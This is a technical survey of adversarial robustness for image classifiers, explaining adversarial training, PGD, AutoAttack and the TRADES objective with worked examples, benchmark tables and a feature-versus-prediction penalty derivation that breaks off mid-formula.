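# Latent-space regularisation for adversarial robustness and its relation to TRADES

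## Adversarial training and what happens inside the network

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels it. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images instead of ordinary ones. Latent-space regularisation adds a requirement, usually that the network's internal layers represent an image and its attacked copy similarly. The most closely related method is TRADES, a 2019 training objective that penalises the difference between the network's output predictions for the two images.

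### The attacker's budget

A classifier receives an image $x$ as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, three per pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ to this list as long as no entry of $\delta$ exceeds a fixed perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in absolute value. This constraint is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the l-infinity norm of a list is the largest absolute value among its entries. The usual budget for small colour images is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale used in image files. If the classifier labels $x$ correctly but labels $x' = x + \delta$ wrongly, then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$.

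The perturbation budget is a conventional stand-in for the vaguer condition that a person would still see the same thing. Because it is exact, researchers can test two defences under the same conditions.

Most of the experiments use four datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. MNIST is by far the easiest, and a defence that works on it may well fail on CIFAR-10.

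### A small classifier, cut in two

A classifier that sorts 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs into cat, dog and frog might use a stack of convolutional layers to turn the 3,072 input numbers into, say, 64 numbers that respond to shapes and textures. These 64 numbers are the features, or latent representation, of the image $x$, written $f(x)$. A last layer $g$ takes weighted sums of the features to produce one score per class, called a logit. The whole network is $h(x) = g(f(x))$.

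The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the logits for a cat picture are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an attack shifts the logits to 2, 3 and 0, the probabilities become about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04, and the network classifies the picture as a dog. The cross-entropy loss, which training ordinarily minimises, is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. In this example it rises from 0.14 to 1.35. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$ and is zero when they are equal. Between the original and attacked predictions, it is about 0.82.

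Methods differ in where they make the cut between $f$ and $g$. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, place it just after the last convolution in a plain convolutional network and at the penultimate layer in a ResNet, a deeper design with shortcut connections. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, extend $f$ up to the softmax. "Features" can therefore be very close to the prediction or several layers away from it. Either way, if $f(x')$ exactly equalled $f(x)$, $g$ would receive the same input twice and the attack could not change the label.

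### Training against the worst case

Standard adversarial training goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the cross-entropy loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that loss small. If the resulting loss were close to zero, the loss would be small for every perturbation within the budget, so none of them could fool the network.

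Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h_\theta(x^t), y)\big) \Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ then brings any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. For example, if a colour value starts at 100, with a step $\alpha$ of 2 levels and a budget $\epsilon$ of 8, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

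An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. It takes little compute, but networks trained on it remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. It can also lead to what Zhang and Wang call label leaking, where the perturbation correlates so strongly with the true label that the network can classify from the perturbation instead of the image. Using more steps makes training correspondingly slower, because each PGD step requires its own forward and backward pass through the network. Ten steps are common in training on CIFAR-10.

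The loss has many peaks, so ten or even a hundred steps might not get near the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around single MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients will hardly do better than PGD, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist that gradient methods don't find. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

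Such figures are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a named attack. Clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered images. A robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed on images where a weaker one failed. PGD in particular can fail when a model's gradients are misleading (gradient masking). *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which has since been the standard test. It combines four attacks: two PGD variants that set their own step size and maximise different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and a gradient-free attack that uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

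### What robustness costs

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trained the same wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 94.9% without it and 87.6% with it, while robust accuracy rose from zero to 44.2%.

Part of the explanation is geometric. An adversarially trained classifier has to separate the small cubes of permitted perturbations around the data points, not just the points themselves, which can require a far more intricate boundary. Mądry and colleagues accordingly found that robust networks need more capacity than ordinary ones. Another part is that some patterns in an image predict its label well but are disrupted by a tiny perturbation, and a network that learns to disregard them loses whatever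 they contributed to its accuracy on clean images.

The same experiment revealed a second problem, which gets less attention. The robust network withstood attack on 98.2% of its training images, but on new images the rate was 54 percentage points lower. The gap for clean accuracy was only 12.4 points. Most of the robustness achieved on the training set therefore does not carry over to new images, and an additional constraint might help it generalise better.

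### How a small change grows

The case for placing that constraint on the features began with *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which compared how a ResNet-50 responded to clean and attacked photographs. In one example, the network mistook a digital clock for a space heater after the attack. For each pair, the paper showed the same feature map, the grid of responses from one internal filter. Clean images produced responses mostly on the meaningful content, while attacked copies also produced strong responses across irrelevant background. Xie and colleagues wrote that the perturbation, though small in pixels, grows gradually as the image passes through the network. Adding filters that smooth the feature maps to an adversarially trained ResNet-152 raised its accuracy under a ten-step attack from 52.5% to 55.7%.

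Bui and colleagues started from this observation when designing their regulariser, citing Xie and colleagues. But Xie and colleagues did not report measuring the growth. They described the noise as easy to see but difficult to quantify, because any change in architecture or training also changes the scale of the features.

The measurement is in an earlier paper, which Xie and colleagues themselves credit. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, computed for each layer $l$ the relative displacement

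$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the output of that layer. Dividing by the size of the clean features removes much of the trouble with scale. They averaged over 30 attacked images with a budget of 16 levels, in an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The displacement grew along the layers and ended far above that of images with random Gaussian noise. Thirty images and one network make a thin sample, but a second experiment in the same paper supports the point from another side.

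Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser to restore the pixels of attacked images to their clean values. At the 16-level budget, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. The remaining perturbation grew through the layers until, at the top, it was nearly as large as it was without denoising. They then trained the same denoiser to match the clean image's logits instead of its pixels, and accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the output contained more pixel noise than the attacked images did. The attacks took no account of the denoiser, so the 69.2% is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who targets it. In the comparison between the two training targets, though, closeness to the clean image in the upper layers mattered far more than closeness in pixels.

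An adversarial perturbation grows much more than random noise of similar size because each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum, and an attacker can choose the changes so that they add up. Suppose a unit has 3,072 inputs with weights of plus or minus one, and each input changes by 8/255. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 1.7. If an attacker matches every sign to its weight, the sum moves by about 96.

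Depth can compound the effect. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the whole network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers that can each stretch by 1.5 allow a total of almost 58, though a given attack may not reach this bound. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found that the relative displacement rose with layer index in a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 whose activations they had rounded to a few bits, and that it rose more steeply with coarser rounding. When they pushed each layer's constant towards one, accuracy under FGSM rose from 39.3% to 49.1% in a full-precision wide ResNet, with no loss on clean images. FGSM is a weak attack, so the gain shows only that limiting the growth can help.

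### Later measurements

Cianfarani and colleagues used a different yardstick, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of images, let $X$ hold the clean features at some layer, one centred row per image, and let $Y$ hold the attacked ones. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is one when the attacked images stand in the same arrangement relative to one another as the clean images do, up to rotation and overall scale, and it approaches zero when the two arrangements are unrelated. In ordinary networks the score decayed to nearly zero by the final layer. Up to a third of the layers, however, all of them early, were barely affected. In adversarially trained networks the score stayed high almost throughout and dropped only in roughly the last ten layers.

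The displacement caused by an attack also grows unevenly across layers. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured the factor by which the squared displacement, adjusted for layer size, changes from one layer to the next. They used harmless image transformations to set a reference level for each transition. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the reference at one or more transitions, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly transformed images. On average, the largest factor made up 70% of the sum of all the factors. This complicates the choice of layer for a regulariser, since a penalty placed before the steep transition would act on features that the attack has hardly moved yet.

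Adversarial training already brings clean and attacked features closer together, even without a loss term for this. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, also found this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both in ordinary supervised networks and in networks trained by contrastive learning, which compares pairs of images. Training with a larger perturbation budget brought the features closer still, especially in the later layers. Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that greater similarity near the end of the network improves robustness. Their experiments do not quite establish this, because they varied how the networks were trained and never varied similarity on its own.

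*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives some evidence that robust accuracy and the stability of a network's features can't be inferred from each other. It compares small fully connected networks on MNIST under three forms of adversarial training, and measures how far attacks displace the penultimate layer. Robust accuracy and feature stability could rank the same defences in opposite orders. The networks are small and MNIST is an easy dataset, but a simple rescaling shows how the two measures can diverge. If we halve every feature in the cat-and-dog classifier and double the weights of its last layer, the displacement under attack halves but every prediction stays the same.

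## The TRADES objective

TRADES is a penalty on predictions, so rescaling the features in this way doesn't affect it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives it by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts and bounding each with a quantity that gradient descent can minimise.

### Natural error and boundary error

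The derivation assumes two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, so the network $h$ needs only one output, a score whose sign gives the predicted label. The prediction is correct when $h(x)y > 0$. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero.

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the probability that the network misclassifies an unaltered image. The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the probability that it misclassifies at least one input within the perturbation budget around the image. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the probability that it classifies the image correctly while the decision boundary lies within $\epsilon$ of it. These satisfy

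$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(h) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(h) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(h)$$

An attack succeeds on an image if the network already misclassifies it, or if the network classifies it correctly but the attacker can push it across the decision boundary. No image falls into both groups, so the robust error is the sum of the natural error (the probability of the first case) and the boundary error (the probability of the second). The boundary error therefore equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

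Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show that the two errors can conflict. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate in strips of width $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on through ten strips. The Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label, has a natural error of 0. But every input is within 0.1 of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can always change the prediction. For example, moving 0.23 to 0.31 changes it from negative to positive. The boundary error and the robust error are therefore both 1. A classifier that labels everything positive has a natural error of 1/2, but it has no decision boundary, so its robust error is also 1/2.

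In this example the attack changes the true label, which a perturbation too small to notice should not do. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object to such explanations on these grounds. People classify slightly perturbed images accurately and robustly, so the task itself doesn't force a trade-off. On CIFAR-10 they found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the labelled training set grew, and they attribute the trade-off to limited data. However, attacks on real images can sometimes change the true label too. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool a very robust network. They estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their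 original label.

### From errors to a loss

Gradient descent can't minimise these errors directly, because the number of mistakes stays constant until the predicted class of some image changes. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss $\phi(h(x)y)$, which is large when the score $h(x)$ has the wrong sign and falls as $h(x)y$ increases. Two examples are the hinge loss, $\phi(u) = \max(1-u, 0)$, and the logistic loss, $\phi(u) = \log_2(1 + e^{-u})$. The average surrogate loss is $\mathcal{R}_\phi(h) = \mathbb{E}\,\phi(h(X)Y)$.

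A surrogate loss $\phi$ is useful only if minimising it also minimises mistakes, and the formal condition for this is classification calibration. If an input is positive with probability $\eta$, a score of $\alpha$ has an expected loss of $\eta\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\phi(-\alpha)$. The loss is calibrated if, whenever $\eta$ differs from 1/2, restricting the score to zero or the wrong sign makes the lowest achievable expected loss strictly higher. With the hinge loss and $\eta = 0.8$, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.4, while the best score that isn't positive is 0, with an expected loss of 1. The difference of 0.6 equals the extra probability of error from choosing the less likely label, 0.8 minus 0.2.

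A function $\psi$ generalises this comparison. It is the largest convex function that lies below the difference in loss, as a function of $\theta = 2\eta - 1$ for $\eta \geq 1/2$. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. Zhang and colleagues use an earlier result by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe that $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(h) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ is at most $\psi^{-1}(\mathcal{R}_\phi(h) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi)$, where a star marks the lowest value any classifier can reach.

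Their Theorem 3.1 adds the boundary error. It requires a calibrated, non-negative loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, and holds for any data distribution, any measurable score function $h$ and any $\lambda > 0$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(h) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(h) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E} \max_{\|X'-X\| \le \epsilon} \phi\big(h(X')h(X)/\lambda\big)$$

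The first term on the right bounds the excess natural error. The second bounds the boundary error, in three steps:

1. Drop the requirement that the network classify the image correctly, and include every image within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. This can only raise the probability.
2. Rewrite closeness to the boundary as the existence of a permitted $x'$ whose score has the opposite sign, so that $h(x')h(x) < 0$. Dividing by a positive $\lambda$ doesn't affect the sign.
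3. Replace the count of such images with $\phi$, which is at least 1 wherever its argument is negative. The condition $\phi(0) \ge 1$ ensures this for losses that never rise with their argument, such as the hinge and logistic losses. It is also why the logistic loss uses base 2, since with natural logarithms $\phi(0)$ would be only 0.69.

The first step removes the label $y$ from the second term, so the penalty also applies to images the network misclassifies. For these images, it discourages the prediction on the attacked image from moving away from the incorrect prediction on the clean image.

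Minimising the bound suggests the two-class TRADES objective:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(h(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\| \le \epsilon} \phi\big(h(X)h(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues omit $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and use $\lambda$ to set the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. In the toy example, a very large $\lambda$ gives the Bayes classifier and a very small one gives the classifier that labels every input positive. Standard adversarial training instead minimises $\phi(h(X')Y)$ at the worst-case $X'$. This loss is also an upper bound on the robust error, but it has no separate term for clean accuracy and no weight to adjust.

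### How tight the bound is

Theorem 3.2 shows that the bound can't be improved for all distributions and classifiers at once. It adds the condition that $\phi(u)$ tends to zero as $u$ grows. Let $P$ be the expected penalty, the last term of the bound. For any target $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any $\xi > 0$, there are a distribution, a score function and a $\lambda$ for which $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(h) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} = \theta$ and

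$$\psi(\theta - P) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_\phi(h) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi \;\le\; \psi(\theta - P) + \xi$$

The left inequality is Theorem 3.1 rearranged. The right one brings the two sides as close together as desired.

The proof uses a special case in which all the data lie on two points, every input gets a negative score, and $\lambda$ is so small that the penalty nearly vanishes. This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the penalty closely follows the boundary error of a trained network.

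Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on telling the digit 1 from the digit 3 in MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. For $\lambda$ between 2 and 5, the right side exceeded the left by 0.006 to 0.007. They call this gap very small, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounded.

### The penalty used in practice

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace $\phi$ with the cross-entropy loss and move $\lambda$ outside it, so that the penalty has weight $\beta = 1/\lambda$. Later papers usually write the penalty as a KL divergence, as do Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*. With $p(x)$ for the vector of class probabilities, the objective is

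$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_Y(X) + \beta \max_{\|X'-X\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(X)\,\|\,p(X')\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ again stands for the weights. The two versions are closely related because the cross-entropy between two distributions equals the entropy of the first plus the KL divergence:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy of the clean prediction doesn't depend on $x'$, so the KL and cross-entropy penalties lead to the same attack, but it depends on the weights, so the training updates differ. In the cat-and-dog example, the clean prediction has an entropy of 0.44 and the KL divergence is 0.82, which gives a cross-entropy of 1.26. If the attack had no effect, the KL penalty would be zero, but the cross-entropy penalty would still be 0.44, and training could lower that value by making the clean prediction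 more confident.

The KL penalty used in practice differs from the penalty in Theorem 3.1. The theorem's penalty is small only when the clean and attacked scores predict the same label with high confidence. With the logistic loss and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.99 when both scores are 0.1 and 0.0002 when both are 3. The KL divergence is zero in both cases. The theorem's penalty is also at least 1 whenever an attack flips the label, but the KL penalty can be much smaller. If an attack shifts a two-class prediction from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the label flips but the divergence is only 0.0008. The KL penalty is therefore not an upper bound on the boundary error, so Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover the objective in common use.

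A weaker guarantee holds. Suppose the clean prediction gives its top class a lead of $m$ over the runner-up. An attack that changes the top class must then produce a KL divergence of at least $m^2/2$. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by their KL divergence. The cat picture has a lead of 0.75, so the minimum is 0.28. A small penalty therefore protects an image only when the label loss has made the clean prediction confident.

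### The training loop

For each batch of images, TRADES training does the following:

1. It copies each image and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every colour value.
2. It takes $K$ PGD steps on the copy, each in the direction that increases the divergence from the clean prediction.
3. It updates the weights once, using the gradient of the clean label loss plus $\beta$ times the divergence.

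On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

The PGD search can't start from the clean image, because the divergence has its minimum there. The derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with respect to the attacked logits is $q - p$, which is zero when the two images are the same. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, so the attacked image would never leave its starting point. The penalty would stay at zero, and TRADES would reduce to ordinary training. Standard adversarial training doesn't have this problem, since the label loss usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

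A result in Wei and colleagues' paper helps explain why such a small offset is enough. Near the clean image,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$$

where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the class probabilities are to each direction of change in the input. The gradient of this expression is $F(x)\delta$, so it shrinks in proportion to the offset. An offset of 0.001 is about a quarter of one colour level and gives a very small gradient. PGD discards the gradient's size, however, and takes a full step of 0.007 anyway.

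### Trading clean accuracy for robustness

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The last column below is the difference between the two accuracies. This is a lower-bound estimate of the boundary error, since a stronger attack could reveal more.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
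|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

As $\beta$ rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5.3. The trade-off almost disappears on MNIST, where robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% over the same range of $\beta$ and clean accuracy fell by just a quarter of a point.

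The main comparison in the TRADES paper used a WRN-34-10, a wide ResNet with 34 layers and ten times the usual width. With $\beta = 1$, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' standard adversarial training. With $\beta = 6$, which has since become the common choice, clean accuracy was 84.92% and robust accuracy 56.61%. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only to 56.43%.

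AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES to 53.08%. In Croce and Hein's results for the separate attacks, most of the drop came from changing the loss. Their self-adjusting PGD lowered accuracy to 55.28% with the usual cross-entropy loss, and to 53.10% with a loss based on differences between logits and aimed at particular wrong classes. Extra steps had achieved little because they kept maximising the same loss. Standard adversarial training lost a similar amount, ending at 44.04%, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points. PGD has overestimated the robustness of some other TRADES runs by much more.

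### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, resembles TRADES but uses a different attack and a different penalty. It first finds $x'$ by maximising the ordinary label loss. Then it updates the weights to minimise

$$\alpha\, L(h(x'), y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(h(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, \|z(x) - z(x')\|_2$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits, $L$ is the label loss and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The last term is the Euclidean (l2) distance between the clean and attacked logits. The attack therefore looks for an input that the network mislabels, and the penalty then reduces a distance that the attack never tried to increase. In TRADES the attack and the penalty use the same quantity.

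Unlike TRADES, logit pairing also penalises changes to the logits that leave the probabilities unchanged. If an attack adds 1 to each of the three logits in the cat-and-dog example, every probability stays the same, so the KL divergence used by TRADES is zero, but the Euclidean distance used by logit pairing is 1.73. Zhang and colleagues also point out that logit pairing has no guarantee like Theorem 3.1, and stronger attacks later broke it.

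### Training on unlabelled images

The TRADES penalty contains no label, so it can also use unlabelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. They used robust self-training, a method from earlier work by Carmon and others. An ordinary classifier first assigns a provisional label to each unlabelled image, and robust training then uses all the images. The attack was 20-step PGD.

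| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Consistency penalty alone on unlabelled images | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Self-training with standard adversarial training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Self-training with TRADES | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The label-free penalty explains little of the improvement. Training that applied only a consistency penalty to the unlabelled images was about one point more robust than TRADES trained without those images, and slightly less accurate on clean images. The large gains came with provisional labels, which let the network also learn from the extra images as labelled examples. Extra data also narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between the two objectives from 9.6 points to 4.6. The improvement over the original TRADES network persisted under AutoAttack, with which Croce and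 Hein measured 59.53% robust accuracy for the model Carmon and colleagues trained with this kind of data.

### The objective in 2025 and 2026

The TRADES penalty, from 2019, is still part of the strongest known defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 budget, the latest of them from 2024. The most robust has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. It applies MeanSparse, a method that makes features sparser after training, to a WRN-94-16, the architecture of Bartoldson and colleagues' strongest model. They trained that model with the TRADES loss at $\beta = 5$, and it reached about 74% robust accuracy without MeanSparse.

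Most of the progress since 2019 has come from sources other than the TRADES objective. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, list results for five networks trained by the TRADES protocol with extra images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They trained the three smaller networks and took the other two from Bartoldson and colleagues. The first row gives the original TRADES network, which used no extra images, for comparison.

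| Network | Synthetic images | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 (2019) | none | 100 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| WRN-28-4 | 1 million | 400 | 87.44 | 58.28 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 88.96 | 61.60 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 90.12 | 64.40 |
| WRN-82-12 | 150 million | 3,000 | 93.04 | 71.41 |
| WRN-94-16 | 500 million | 10,000 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

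Robust accuracy rises by 20.6 points from the first row to the last, with essentially the same penalty throughout. The first 8.5 points are the gain from the original network to a slightly shallower one trained with a million synthetic images. The extra data doesn't account for all of this gain, because the newer training recipe also averages the weights over time and uses a different activation function. The other 12.1 points came with more images, longer training and larger networks. The exact split is uncertain because Stalder and colleagues' own runs scored slightly below published results for the same settings.

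Stalder and colleagues contribute a preprocessor that adds random noise to an image and then smooths it. A WRN-82-12 with this preprocessor reached 74.32% under AutoAttack, above the last row of the table. It reached 73.00%, slightly below that row, under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. They suspect that gradient masking accounts for part of the preprocessor's benefit.

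More scale is unlikely to improve the method much. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and 300 million different synthetic images. Fitting curves to many training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is also roughly their estimate of human accuracy on adversarially perturbed images. Reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the data-centre chips available in 2024. All these runs used the TRADES loss, so the results don't show whether another loss would do better with the same resources.

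The top robust models have high clean accuracy, but they still trail ordinary networks. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even the leaderboard's most robust model is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

TRADES also remains a standard baseline for new methods. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random and worst-case perturbations, includes it among the training methods it compares. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) used the KL term from TRADES as a possible warning sign of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness in networks trained with single-step attacks. The term responded, but later than *SORA*'s own measure, which compares gradients from successive attack steps.

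Some of the proposed replacements come from the same kind of theory. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops bounds for the functions that a given family of models can represent, whereas Theorem 3.1 compares a classifier with the best of all possible functions. A loss derived from these bounds beat a strong TRADES baseline by 1.12 points in robust accuracy and 2.54 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, and by 0.29 and 0.95 points on SVHN. Wei and colleagues instead change the attack. One of their methods moves each image along the direction in which the Fisher matrix predicts the largest change in the class probabilities, then trains on the ordinary label loss. They ran AutoAttack with a limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation, so their results aren't comparable with the leaderboard figures above.

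Comparisons with TRADES also depend on the choice of $\beta$. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a training method meant to reduce the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, sets $\beta$ to 1 for its TRADES baseline. On a WRN-32-10, this baseline reaches 87.20% clean accuracy and 49.81% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.10% and 53.29% for one version of the new method. The original TRADES network, which is slightly deeper and uses $\beta = 6$, reaches 84.92% and 53.08%. Compared with that network, the new method gains about three points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

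## How a penalty on features relates to a penalty on predictions

TRADES and latent regularisers are most closely linked when the regulariser compares features from the layer just before the logits. Only a linear map and a softmax then separate the features from the predictions, so we can use simple mathematics to work out how far one penalty controls the other.

Let $f$ and $f'$ be the features of the clean and attacked inputs, and let $p$ and $p'$ be the corresponding class probabilities. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix $W$ with one row $w_j$ per class, so the logits are $z = Wf$ and $z' = Wf'$. The attack therefore shifts the logits by $d = W(f' - f)$.

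### Close features give close predictions

Let $\Lambda(z) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$. Substituting the softmax into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \Lambda(z') - \Lambda(z) - p^\top d$$

This identity is also a step in a proof in *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), a paper on learning to play games from recorded data. The gradient of $\Lambda$ is $p$, so the divergence is the error made by extending $\Lambda$ in a straight line from $z$ to $z'$. That error depends on the curvature of $\Lambda$, whose matrix of second derivatives is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Along the shift $d$ the curvature is

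$$d^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)d = \sum_i p_i d_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i d_i\Big)^2$$

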